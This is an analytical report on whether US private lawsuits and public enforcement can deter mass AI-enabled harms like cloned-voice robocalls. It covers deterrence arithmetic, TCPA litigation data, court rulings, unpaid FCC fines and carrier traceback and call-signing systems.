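# Can Lawsuits Keep Pace with AI Harms Produced at High Volume?

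## How enforcement by lawsuit works and what volume does to it

Enforcement by lawsuit, or private enforcement, means that the people a law protects enforce it by suing whoever breaks it. Much US law on credit records, telemarketing, copyright and privacy relies on it. The legal basis is a *private right of action*, a statutory right for an injured person to sue the violator directly without waiting for *public enforcement*, which is action by a regulator, prosecutor or attorney general. Breaking a law ten million times used to take staff and money. AI software has removed much of the need for both in cloned-voice calls, fake sexual images and automated fraud, which raises the question of whether injured people and their lawyers can still keep up.

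Suppose a swindler uses software to imitate a young woman's voice and calls her father to ask for bail money. If the father pays $8,000 and later learns who called, he has an ordinary lawsuit with one defendant, a loss his bank records prove, and enough at stake to interest a lawyer. Now suppose the swindler places ten million such calls. Nearly everyone hangs up, but 25 people pay $8,000 each, for a total of $200,000, or two cents a call. The other recipients lose half a minute and perhaps some peace of mind, and hardly any of them has a loss worth a filing fee. This is an example of *high-volume harm*, meaning many similar injuries that are each cheap to cause and often too small to be worth a lawsuit alone.

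### The tools that make small claims worth bringing

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer, win or lose, so a rational person does not sue over ten dollars. Legislatures have changed that calculation in two ways. *Statutory damages* are a sum set by law for each violation, which the plaintiff can collect without proving the size of the loss. Fee-shifting makes a losing defendant pay the winner's lawyer. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the files that credit bureaus keep on people, provides both. A consumer who proves a willful violation can collect between $100 and $1,000 in statutory damages, plus legal fees.

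A *class action* is one lawsuit that decides the similar claims of many people together. A few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds every member who has not opted out. The lawyers usually take their fee from the total recovered. A $100 claim is hardly worth suing over alone, but 50,000 of them make a $5 million case. A judge must first agree that the claims are alike enough to decide together, and defendants fight hard on that point.

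US federal courts also require *standing*, meaning that plaintiffs must show a concrete injury of their own. Congress cannot remove this requirement because it comes from the Constitution. Thomas Robins sued Spokeo, a people-search website, under the credit reporting act over a profile that described him as a married, well-off father with a job and a graduate degree, which he said was all wrong. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a bare procedural violation of the statute is not enough for standing, and sent the case back for closer review of whether Robins's injury was concrete.

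*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied the rule to a class of 8,185 people. The credit bureau TransUnion had flagged them as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing little more than first and last names. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses. The Court held, five to four, that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the careless flagging. It compared the other files to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer. More than three-quarters of the class lost that claim, although TransUnion had flagged everyone in it the same way. Plaintiffs seeking statutory damages therefore don't have to prove how large their injury was, but in federal court they still have to show that they were injured. That matters for automated violations because many affect a person only slightly, such as a call that nobody answered or a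 false profile that nobody opened. State courts set their own rules and can be more generous to plaintiffs.

A public enforcer can act without being a victim. A regulator can often demand records before it files a case, and a prosecutor can ask for prison. But an agency has a fixed budget and its own priorities, and may never pursue a given violation. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, attribute the choice between private and public enforcement mainly to information. When victims know who hurt them, a right to damages gives them a reason to act on that knowledge, which may be why contract and accident law is mostly enforced privately. When victims do not know, or the culprit is hard to find, society may need public investigators.

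### Four things a suit needs

A private suit achieves something only if the plaintiff can find the violator, sue in a court with jurisdiction over them, prove an injury, and collect money.

The father in the example heard his daughter's voice, which does not identify the caller, and the number on his screen may be false. He can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order phone companies to hand over their records, but that takes a lawyer, and the trail may run through several carriers. If it ends abroad, a US judge may enter a judgment that no court in the caller's country will enforce. The father can prove his case more easily than people who hung up, because he has a record of a bank transfer. Even if he wins, the defendant may be *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay what a court orders or beyond the court's reach. Larger penalties do not deter such a defendant.

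The chances of meeting these conditions multiply. If a plaintiff has an even chance of meeting each of the first three, the chance of meeting all three is one in eight, and that doesn't account for whether the caller has assets.

Volume makes only some of the four worse. A single investigation can identify the caller behind every call in a campaign, and one set of call logs can prove millions of violations as easily as one, so identification and proof take less work per call as volume grows. Collecting what the caller owes gets harder, because each call increases the debt but adds almost nothing to the caller's assets.

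### The arithmetic of deterrence

A penalty deters someone weighing a violation when the probability of paying it, times its amount, exceeds the gain from the violation. Jeremy Bentham had the basic idea in 1789, and the economist Gary Becker revived it in 1968 in the article that founded the modern theory of deterrence.

Polinsky and Shavell use the same product to work out how large a fine should be. If a violation does harm *h* and the violator pays with probability *p*, the right fine is *h*/*p*. The violator then expects to pay *p* × *h*/*p* = *h*, and goes ahead only if the gain is greater than the harm. If one violator in ten pays, the fine should be ten times the harm. In *liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008) applies the same correction to damages in private suits when injurers are hard to identify.

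Becker argued that because catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, a government can double the fine, halve the policing and keep deterrence the same. Repeating this leads to the largest possible fine and a small chance of having to pay it. Statutory damages far above the actual loss fit this reasoning. Polinsky and Shavell give reasons to stop short of the maximum: people who fear large losses suffer from the risk itself, and if every offence carries the top penalty, nobody has a reason to choose a milder offence. Penalties for high-volume harm are also limited by what defendants own, since they cannot pay more than that.

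In the calling example, the caller gains $0.02 a call, and US robocall law sets damages at $500 a call. Since $500 is 25,000 times two cents, paying damages on one call in 25,000 wipes out the gain. On these figures private suits look powerful, because if 400 of the ten million recipients each collected $500, they would take back the caller's whole $200,000 gain.

But recipients' chances of collecting are not independent, because none can collect unless somebody identifies the caller, and then all the claims come due together. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance of that one event and on how much the caller can lose. Suppose the caller has $1 million, including the proceeds of the calls. Ten million calls create $5 billion in liability, but the caller can lose at most $1 million. To outweigh a $200,000 gain, the chance of a suit that ends in payment must exceed 20%.

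| Calls | Gain | Liability at $500 a call | Most the caller can lose | Chance of paying must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $40 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.004% |
| 100,000 | $2,000 | $50 million | $1 million | 0.2% |
| 1 million | $20,000 | $500 million | $1 million | 2% |
| 10 million | $200,000 | $5 billion | $1 million | 20% |
| 50 million | $1 million | $25 billion | $1 million | 100% |

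The caller's wealth runs out, on paper, at 2,000 calls, when the campaign has earned $40. Every call after that brings two cents and no additional exposure. Raising damages to $5,000 a call would not change a single figure in the last column. And a caller who keeps all but $150,000 out of a court's reach has nothing to fear from lawsuits over ten million calls, since even a certain judgment takes less than the calls brought in. (The table assumes a caller who cares only about averages. Someone who dreads ruin would stop at lower odds, though a person working through a disposable shell company has less to dread.)

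*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the expected payment of an actor who has caused harm as *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the probability of a suit, *h* the harm and *y* the actor's assets. Whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the actor takes less care than would be best for society. The model treats *q* and *y* as separate quantities, but in practice *y* affects *q*, because a lawyer who works for a share of the recovery turns down a case when there is nothing to recover.

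Prison is the usual next step when a person cannot pay any more, but private plaintiffs cannot ask for it. Polinsky and Shavell's rule is to fine a person up to the limit of their wealth first, and to add prison only if the extra deterrence prevents enough harm to justify it.

### Why few injured people claim

The 20% threshold concerns what happens if somebody sues, but most injured people never do. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. A person has to see an experience as an injury, hold someone responsible for it, and then ask them for a remedy. The paper's example is asbestosis, a lung disease that became a basis for compensation only when shipyard workers stopped taking for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Most injuries go no further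 than these early stages and never reach a lawyer or a court.

A claim over a cloned-voice call can fail at every one of these stages. The listener may not realise that the voice was synthetic, and does not know who placed the call, so has nobody to ask for a remedy. Statutory damages and fee-shifting don't help this person, because they improve the odds at the last stage, for people who already know whom to sue. Felstiner and colleagues suspected the same of the legal-aid and small-claims reforms of their time. A class action works better because most members need not have noticed anything wrong, but it still needs one plaintiff who has identified the defendant.

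Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, measured part of this attrition. Their telephone survey in January 1980 covered about 1,000 households in each of five federal court districts and asked about problems over the previous three years, mostly ones worth at least $1,000 (roughly $4,000 today). Some 42% of households reported at least one. Among the grievances that had run their course, 71.8% had led to a claim against the other side. Of those claims, 62.6% met resistance and became disputes, and 11.2% of the disputes reached a court filing. Multiplying these rates gives about 5% of grievances reaching a filing. The same calculation gives 2% for consumer problems and less than 1% for discrimination, largely because people who reported discrimination made a claim only 29.4% of the time. Miller and Sarat thought that looking for another job or home often seemed easier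 than fighting over the one they had been denied.

These figures make the system look better than it is at handling high-volume harm, because the survey started from grievances that people had already recognised and left out most of the small ones. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, which draws on more recent Federal Trade Commission surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017, found that victims complained to anyone beyond family and friends in about 45% of cases. That figure includes complaints to the seller, the bank and the Better Business Bureau, a private complaints body. Few people complained to a government agency, according to the headline of Public Citizen's *New study confirms that few consumers complain to government agencies*. Public enforcers who rely on complaints therefore miss much of the same harm.

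The number of suits also does not settle at a sensible level by itself. Shavell gives a case in which a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would prevent it entirely, but the harm is smaller than the cost of suing. Nobody sues, so the injurer doesn't take the precaution. If the threat of a suit had been credible, the injurer would have taken it and no suit would have happened. Private claims are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

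### When regulation does better

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether society should control a risk through liability after the fact or rules beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Cost tends to favour liability, because courts are needed only when harm has occurred, while inspectors must be paid regardless. For mass cloned-voice calls, ability to pay and the chance of escape both favour rules. Knowledge partly does too, because a phone company can see the pattern across calls, while a recipient sees only one.

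In the 1983 model, a regulator cannot observe each party's circumstances, so it must set one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability lets each party adjust its care to the risk it knows it creates. Regulation works better than liability if *q* or *y* is low enough, or if the parties are so similar that a uniform rule fits them well. In a wide range of other cases, it is best to use both, with a looser rule than regulation alone would need, because the fear of suits makes the riskier parties take more care than the rule requires. If *q* or *y* is very low, liability adds nothing. Scam calls are close to that case. A uniform rule also fits them well, because a flat ban on impersonating someone's daughter for money burdens no honest business.

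Shavell's model, however, assumes that everyone obeys the regulatory standard, and a caller whom no plaintiff can find can ignore a regulator just as easily. For the rule to work, it has to bind someone who will comply. The obvious candidate is an *intermediary*, a company that harmful traffic must pass through, such as a phone carrier, platform, host or bank. Shavell's remedies for judgment-proof injurers include this idea, as liability for a party that has some control over the one who cannot pay. His other remedies are minimum assets as a condition of entering the business, safety rules and criminal law.

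### Two shapes of high-volume harm

Ten million illegal calls could come from thousands of small operators hiding behind false numbers or from one well-known company with a careless marketing department, and nearly everything about enforcement would differ between the two cases. The law professors McKenna and Hartzog (2026) argue in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* that even when an activity occurs billions of times, the right response depends on whether there are 100 bad actors or a million.

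When there are many small or hidden violators, the difficulty is finding them and collecting damages. Each new defendant requires a new investigation and may turn out to be unable to pay. Larger damages do little here, for the reason in the table. McKenna and Hartzog suggest looking for choke points instead. They cite copyright law, where judges justify holding the suppliers of copying tools and services liable because suing every individual copier is hopeless.

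A single large firm with many victims is nearly the opposite case. It is easy to find, it has money to pay a judgment, and its own records prove what it did. A class action works well against such a firm, but the damages can be too high. If $500 a call makes sense because callers almost never pay, it makes much less sense against a firm that will almost certainly face a suit covering every call at once. A company with $50 billion in assets that made ten million unlawful calls would owe the full $5 billion for a gain of $200,000. By the *h*/*p* formula, a penalty should fall towards the actual harm as the probability of paying approaches 1, but a fixed statutory sum does not. Wrongful findings of liability also discourage useful activity, as Polinsky and Shavell note, and an error multiplied by ten million would discourage it strongly.

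McKenna and Hartzog add an objection that applies even where class actions work as designed. They separate cases where "scale is more", meaning more of the same harm, from cases where "scale is different", meaning new kinds of harm appear past some volume. Their examples of the second include misinformation so plentiful that people stop believing anything is true, and facial recognition so common that nobody is anonymous in public. A class action adds up its members' losses and has no duty to people outside the class. Money for past injuries may also not fix the new problem, so they suggest that an injunction, a court order to change conduct, will sometimes fit better than damages. They also think suits over individual deceptions look futile once the deception is automated. They argue from examples and do not say at what volume "more" turns into "different". Voice cloning plausibly crosses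 that line at some volume. Once enough people have heard of scam calls that use cloned voices, a father may hang up on his real daughter, and neither of them would have a claim against anyone.

An AI product can also involve both defendants who are easy to sue and defendants who are hard to sue. A company that sells voice-cloning software is a single firm with an address, but the customers who misuse it may be thousands of strangers. Whether victims can sue the company or must pursue its customers depends on whether the law holds the company liable for what those customers do.

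## Robocall lawsuits and fines in the United States

The $500 figure in the calling example comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main US law on automated calls. Phone users have been able to sue for a fixed sum per call under the act for 35 years. In that time, calls have become so cheap to place that Americans now receive about 50 billion robocalls a year. The act is therefore a long-running test of private lawsuits against high-volume harm.

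### What the act bans and who can sue

The TCPA restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice or an automatic dialling system. Except in emergencies, callers need the recipient's prior consent to make such calls to a mobile phone. Landlines get less protection. Companies need a household's consent to play it a recorded advertisement, but political groups can send recorded messages to landlines without consent. The act also covers junk faxes, and it led to the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of numbers that telemarketers may not call without consent or an existing business relationship. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, writes the detailed rules and has long treated text messages as calls.

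Anyone who receives an illegal autodialled or artificial-voice call can bring a *robocall claim*, even over a single call. A *do-not-call claim* requires more than one call within 12 months from the same business, in breach of the do-not-call rules. Damages rise from $500 to $1,500 a call if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly, according to *Best Practices in Today's Fast-Changing TCPA Environment*, a National Consumer Law Center guide for lawyers who represent consumers.

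A separate 2009 law bans falsifying caller ID to defraud, but it gives victims no right to sue under it, even though a false number makes any other case they bring harder. NCLC argues that people can still sue telemarketers who withhold their number, because that breaks an older rule in the FCC's do-not-call regulations.

The TCPA also doesn't make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyer, as the credit reporting act does, so the lawyer's fee has to come out of the recovery. A third of one $500 claim is only $167, which pushes lawyers towards class actions. In the first ten months of 2025, they filed 76.4% of TCPA suits as class actions, compared with 4.7% of suits under the federal debt-collection act and 1.3% under the credit reporting act, according to National Law Review's *NUMBERS DON'T LIE* (2025). The article is by Troutman Amin, a law firm that defends companies against TCPA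 suits, and its counts come from WebRecon, which tracks consumer litigation.

An individual suit can make sense for someone who gets many calls from one company, since 20 willful violations are worth $30,000. People without lawyers filed 304 TCPA suits in 2025, about one in nine, according to *TCPA Litigation Trends 2025* (2026) by CompliancePoint, a firm that advises telemarketers on compliance.

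### Counting the lawsuits and the calls

The table shows WebRecon's lawsuit counts alongside call volume estimates from YouMail, which offers call-blocking services. The 2026 figures are partial.

| Year | TCPA suits | Of which class actions | Robocalls | Suits per billion robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,788 | 915 by October | 52.8 billion | 53 |
| 2025 | 2,810 | 1,807 by October | 52.5 billion | 54 |
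| 2026 | 1,394 by May | 1,371 by July | 4.2 billion in April | 79 in April |

There was about one lawsuit for every 19 million robocalls in 2025. This ratio is calculated from yearly lawsuit totals in National Law Review's *TCPA CLASS ACTION FILINGS EXPLODE* (2025) and Shipkevich PLLC's *December 2025 Litigation Update*, and call totals in Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*.

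That ratio counts all robocalls, but many are lawful, and people want some of them, such as pharmacy reminders and notices of school closures. YouMail estimates that unwanted telemarketing and scam calls total nearly 30 billion a year. Against those calls alone, the 2025 figure rises to about 94 suits per billion, or one for every 11 million calls. But one class action can cover millions of calls, so the share of unwanted calls covered by a lawsuit must be much larger than one in 11 million. That share can't be calculated because nobody publishes the number of calls at issue in each case. TCPA suits also cover text messages, which YouMail's count of voice calls probably leaves out.

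Sources disagree about how much robocall lawsuits rose in 2025. TCPAWorld's *TCPA AVALANCHE* (2025), a post on Troutman Amin's blog, reported that class actions had risen 97% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. But WebRecon's monthly counts for 2024 add up to 1,507 suits by October, while its total for the year is 2,788. That leaves 1,281 suits for November and December, more than four times the earlier monthly rate, and the published summaries don't explain the jump. With those two months included, suits rose by less than 1% in 2025. CompliancePoint, which keeps its own count, found no such spike and reported a 60% rise, from 1,641 suits in 2024 to 2,628 in 2025. The two counts are fairly close for 2025 but differ widely for 2024.

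Filings rose again in early 2026 and then dropped. WebRecon counted 255 class actions in April, a monthly record, according to TCPAWorld's *APRIL TCPA FILINGS OFF THE CHART* (2026). In May, total suits fell 18.2% from the month before, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *May 2026 Consumer Litigation Filings* (2026). July had only 108 class actions, 45% fewer than July 2025. Filings for the year to date were still 9.7% ahead, and one month is too little to show that the rise has ended. TCPAWorld's *WOAH TCPA CLASS ACTIONS DOWN MASSIVELY IN JULY* (2026) offers several guesses at the cause, including tougher judges, confusion over the rules on text messages and the illness of one prolific plaintiffs' lawyer. The last guess is more plausible because CompliancePoint found that a single law firm filed 20.2% of all TCPA suits in 2025.

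Robocall volume has changed little as litigation has risen and fallen. Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, the most in a year, and 49% of them were telemarketing or suspected scams, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). With 108 class actions, that is about 25 per billion calls. YouMail's yearly total has stayed between roughly 50 and 55 billion for five years. The total for the 12 months to July 2026 was 48.7 billion, the lowest since September 2022, but the drop is far too small to credit to lawsuits with any confidence. Volume might have grown without the lawsuits, but the figures do not show that years with more suits bring noticeably fewer calls.

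### The defendants

Financial companies were the defendants in 39.2% of the TCPA suits that CompliancePoint counted in 2025, retailers in 17.3% and insurers in 8.1%. About 80 defendants faced suits in all three years from 2023 to 2025, and 56 of them were financial companies or insurers. Most of the defendants are businesses with customers, a trading name and an address where they can be served, though some of the "financial" ones may be dubious lenders. A plaintiff had to identify each defendant before filing, so the data largely exclude callers whom nobody could trace.

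Much of the harm from robocalls comes from overseas callers. About 90% of all robocalls appear to originate in the United States, according to *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. But the briefing also quotes research finding that a "significant proportion, if not the majority" of illegal robocalls start overseas, and it describes those callers as beyond the reach of US enforcement.

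One of the biggest robocall campaigns of July 2026 told people they had qualified for a personal loan they had never asked for, often for as much as $45,000. It placed more than 40 million calls from thousands of numbers, and YouMail judged it likely to be illegal. At $500 a call, its operators would owe more than $20 billion. To collect any of it, a plaintiff would first have to find out who placed the calls.

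Private suits under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) mostly reach large, visible firms. Class actions work best against these firms, but fixed damages are also most likely to be excessive for them.

### Technical claims and repeat plaintiffs

Companies say that the act punishes ordinary businesses for small mistakes. TCPAWorld's *RECORD SETTING* (2026) counted 220 new class actions in March 2026 and says each could expose a company to billions of dollars and put it out of business. Troutman Amin, which publishes TCPAWorld, has an interest in alarming its readers, but a large retailer that misreads a consent rule could owe billions at $500 a text.

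Many of the mistakes involve consent. FCC rules let people withdraw consent by any reasonable means, so a company has to recognise a request even when a customer words it oddly or sends it to the wrong place. Banks and utilities told the FCC that this takes expensive manual work and leads to mistakes. *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for the FCC's meeting of 30 September 2026, would instead let each caller choose one exclusive method for withdrawing consent. NCLC had supported that idea, as long as the method was easy, automated and clearly disclosed. Because a consumer group was willing to loosen the rule, the businesses' complaint probably has some merit.

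The other complaint is about repeat plaintiffs, who seem to defendants to be collecting violations as a business. CompliancePoint found that 397 plaintiffs who filed at least two TCPA suits in 2025 brought 54% of that year's cases. The most active plaintiff filed 52, and 88% of the 25 most active sued companies in four or more industries.

Consumer lawyers respond that the alleged slip is often a real violation hidden by a false record of consent. NCLC describes marketers who are paid for each customer they deliver and who use bots, or people hired to click, to copy someone's details from one website into a consent form on another, which that person never saw. A salesperson can also forge an electronic signature, or a company can show the court a web page that was not online on the day in question. NCLC advises lawyers to check old versions of the page in the Internet Archive and stresses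 that the caller has to prove consent.

Repeat filing does not settle who is right, because an injured person and someone hunting for damages could produce the same court records. Someone whose number has spread through many marketing lists will get illegal calls from several industries. After one case, that person will know how to bring the next, having got past the stages at which most injured people drop out.

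CompliancePoint tells telemarketers that "suppression lists" of known repeat plaintiffs are now essential, so that their systems never dial those numbers. A firm that follows this advice lowers its legal risk without making fewer illegal calls to anyone else. Lawsuits therefore deter illegal calls to other people less than one would expect from the number filed.

### How the Supreme Court changed the act's reach

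Facebook sent Noah Duguid text alerts about logins to a Facebook account, although he had never had one. He sued, claiming that Facebook's system was an autodialler. The TCPA defines an autodialler as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the equipment must actually use such a generator, so equipment that only dials from a stored list does not count.

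Companies usually text lists of customers and prospects rather than random numbers, so the ruling removed most marketing texts from the autodialler part of the robocall claim. A lull in litigation followed, according to Goodwin's *Consumer Financial Services* (2026), a review by a corporate law firm. Plaintiffs could still sue over artificial or recorded voices, which the act covers whatever equipment places the call. For texts, they turned to the do-not-call claim.

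WilmerHale's *Year-in-Review* (2025) recounts that *McLaughlin v. McKesson* (2025) began as a class action over junk faxes, in which the lower courts treated an FCC ruling about online fax services as binding. The Supreme Court held that trial courts in such cases must interpret the act for themselves. The plaintiff wanted to escape the FCC ruling because it helped the defendant. But Goodwin describes the FCC's earlier record as more than a decade of interpretation that favoured consumers, so on the whole consumers had more to lose from the decision.

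In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the FCC rule that consent to recorded sales calls must be in writing. Spoken consent is now enough there, and disputes over it may depend on which witness the court believes. In *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, decided on 14 July 2026, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that a text message is not a "telephone call" for do-not-call claims, because telephones carried sound when the act was passed in 1991. NCLC calls the distinction spurious, noting that the act also protects pagers, which displayed characters much as a phone displays a text.

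After *Duguid* and *Steidinger*, someone in Chicago who is on the do-not-call list and gets a hundred sales texts has little chance of a federal claim. *Duguid* blocks the robocall claim unless the sender used a random or sequential number generator, and *Steidinger* blocks the do-not-call claim. Someone in a state outside the Seventh Circuit can still bring the do-not-call claim, at least until the court there rules on the question. Several states have passed their own telemarketing laws, which Goodwin expects to produce more private suits.

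### AI voices

Even after these rulings, lawsuits over AI voice calls are among the easier ones to bring. The act bans calls made with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without consent, and in February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that this includes AI-generated voices. Because the ban depends on the voice, *Duguid* does not help the caller. After *McLaughlin*, courts no longer have to follow the FCC's ruling, but a caller would still need to persuade a judge that an AI-generated voice is not "artificial."

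Proving that a call used an AI voice is a bigger obstacle. Someone who hears a fluent voice selling insurance may take it for a person, and a call that a live person dials by hand gives no grounds for a robocall claim. The FCC proposed rules in August 2024 that would require callers to disclose AI-generated calls, and a bill before Congress in 2026 would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. Without such a rule, a plaintiff may not learn whether a person or a machine made the call until after suing and obtaining the company's records. The published counts of TCPA suits don't show how many concern AI sales calls. WebRecon's summaries sort cases by statute and by whether they are class actions, and CompliancePoint sorts them by industry, plaintiff, law firm and state.

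The best-known AI robocalls came two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. Thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. Caller ID showed the number of a prominent local political operative who was not involved. Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, said he wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI.

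The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, under the caller ID law rather than the TCPA. The fine equals what 4,000 recipients would collect if each won the maximum $1,500 for a willful violation. A jury acquitted him of criminal voter suppression. The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan civic group, and several voters also sued him in federal court, in *League of Women Voters v. Kramer*. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that he faced civil damages under federal law as well as fines. Kramer was unusually easy to pursue because he lived in the United States and admitted what he had done. Even so, the FCC had to refer the unpaid fine to the Justice Department on 3 December 2024.

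In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative campaign group, asked the FCC to allow non-commercial political calls to mobile phones in an artificial or recorded voice without the recipient's consent. The request includes AI-generated voices, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). The group notes that landlines already receive such calls. Its president, David McIntosh, argued in ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) that the Constitution protects a conversation with a voter at least as much as a delivery update.

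The group proposes a limit of three calls to each person in 30 days and a right to opt out. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, an appeal published by NCLC, Rouzer (2026) objects that this limit means little when many committees, campaigns and non-profits could each make three calls. If 20 groups called one voter, the limit would allow 60 calls a month. Callers would also have ten days to stop after an opt-out request.

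The petition matters for private lawsuits because robocall claims depend on a lack of consent. If the FCC granted it, a voter who received an unwanted AI call from a campaign would usually have no federal claim over the missing consent, though laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply. *McLaughlin* might not help the voter, because the FCC would be using its power under the act to create exemptions, not interpreting a disputed word. The petition was still before the FCC on 30 October, four days before the midterm elections, when the privacy group EPIC urged the agency to reject it. News outlets have reported no decision since.

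### Fines that go unpaid

Public enforcement has done worse than private suits at collecting money from robocallers. In 2024 the FCC received 33,137 informal complaints under the act's rules on robocalls and junk faxes and 73,028 under its do-not-call rules, with some complaints counted under both. It issued one order imposing a fine that year, the one against Kramer, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any fines for violations of the robocall laws in 2024.

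The FCC can impose a fine but cannot go to court to collect it. If the caller does not pay, the agency has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which often cannot find the caller or has more pressing cases. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FCC referred nine cases between January 2018 and November 2023, and that the department actively pursued two. One of the nine concerned Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, whose calls in 2020 falsely told voters in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million and referred the debt in July 2023.

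The larger penalties appear to have brought in little money. The Congressional Research Service says that the Justice Department "recovered" a $9.9 million penalty in 2024 from an Idaho man over thousands of calls with falsified caller ID. But the FCC reports that the government collected nothing that year, so "recovered" probably refers to a court judgment, not money received. The department also won a $10 million penalty against a company that had facilitated billions of illegal robocalls, but agreed to suspend payment because the company could not pay. Even paid in full, the penalty would have come to at most a cent per call.

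Congress has mainly responded by making penalties easier to impose. The TRACED Act of 2019 allowed the FCC to fine robocallers without first sending a warning, added a penalty for intentional violations and gave the agency four years to act on them instead of one. None of those changes helps find callers or seize their assets. The Congressional Research Service lists giving the FCC wider power to collect its own fines as one option for Congress. That could help with debtors like Kramer, whom the government can find, but not with a company that has nothing left or a caller whom no one has identified. The FCC has relied more on phone companies to deal with those callers, because phone companies can trace a call back through the network and block the traffic even if no fine is collected.

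## Cutting robocallers off at the phone network

A suspicious robocall typically passes through about five phone companies before reaching the person who answers. Each company knows which one passed it the call and can refuse to accept more calls from that company. Since the TRACED Act of 2019, the FCC has built its enforcement system on these relationships. It puts duties on carriers as well as callers because carriers need access to the network to stay in business. Victims don't have to sue, and blocking calls prevents callers from earning money on them even if those callers couldn't pay a court judgment.

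### Signing the caller's number

STIR/SHAKEN is a technical standard that lets phone companies vouch for the number shown on caller ID. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, with one of three grades. *Full attestation* means the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. *Partial attestation* means it knows the customer but cannot vouch for the number. *Gateway attestation* is for unverified calls, such as those arriving from foreign networks. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and uses the grade to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

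Large carriers had to start signing calls by June 2021, and nearly all others by the end of 2023. The signing standard works only on internet-based networks, and many small carriers still use older equipment. The Congressional Research Service reports that large carriers have passed 95% implementation, but that only about 21% of smaller carriers' calls run on internet-based networks. About 45% of all call traffic is fully signed.

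The signature covers only the phone number. The system can't check what the caller says or whether software is generating the voice, so a scammer who rents a real number from a careless provider can get the top grade for a call in a cloned voice.

The Congressional Research Service attributes a drop of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022 to signing. But in July 2022 the FCC blocked the largest illegal robocall operation it had ever investigated, so signing probably caused only part of the drop.

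### Tracing a call back

A signature can identify the company that vouched for a call. If the signature is missing or false, investigators have to trace the call back to its source. The FCC has designated the Industry Traceback Group, which the trade association USTelecom set up in 2015, to do this work.

A trace begins with a consumer complaint, a carrier's report or a police referral. The group asks the company that delivered the call which company passed it on, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the caller's provider or a company that will not answer. Each provider has 24 hours to reply, so tracing a call through five providers takes at most five days if they all meet the deadline. The caller's provider must investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls, closing the account if necessary.

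The Industry Traceback Group (2025) gave the FCC these figures for its work on robocalls:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Providers identified | 699 | 714 |
| Providers identified for the first time | 270 | 275 |
| Providers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed traces that ended with the caller warned or cut off | 84% | 69% |
| Subpoenas and investigative demands received | 198 | 330 |

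About 3,600 traces are few compared with the roughly 50 billion robocalls made each year, but each trace samples a campaign that may include millions of calls. The jump in subpoenas and demands suggests that the traces also help enforcers find defendants.

The fall from 84% to 69% is less encouraging. The group does not explain the drop, but it describes new ways that providers avoid being traced. Some pose as other companies by using lookalike web addresses, and a growing number reply that they cannot find the call on their network. In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, the provider blamed a hacked customer account.

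In 2025, the provider that originated a suspicious call had also signed it in 65% of traces, according to *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary by TransNexus, which sells call-signing software. In about 75 traces, a call from a falsified number had a signature with the top grade. Signing therefore does more to identify a careless provider afterwards than to stop its calls.

### Removing a provider from the network

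The FCC punishes such a provider mainly through the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register that opened in April 2021. Every voice provider must file an entry that identifies the company and its owners, describes its measures against illegal calls and promises to answer trace requests within 24 hours. Carriers may accept calls directly only from providers in the register. When the FCC removes a provider, the others have two business days to stop taking its calls, which effectively shuts it out of the US phone network.

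For most faulty entries, the FCC sends a notice, then orders the provider to fix the problem or explain itself within 14 days, and then removes the provider. If the FCC considers the violation willful, it can remove the provider ten days after a single notice.

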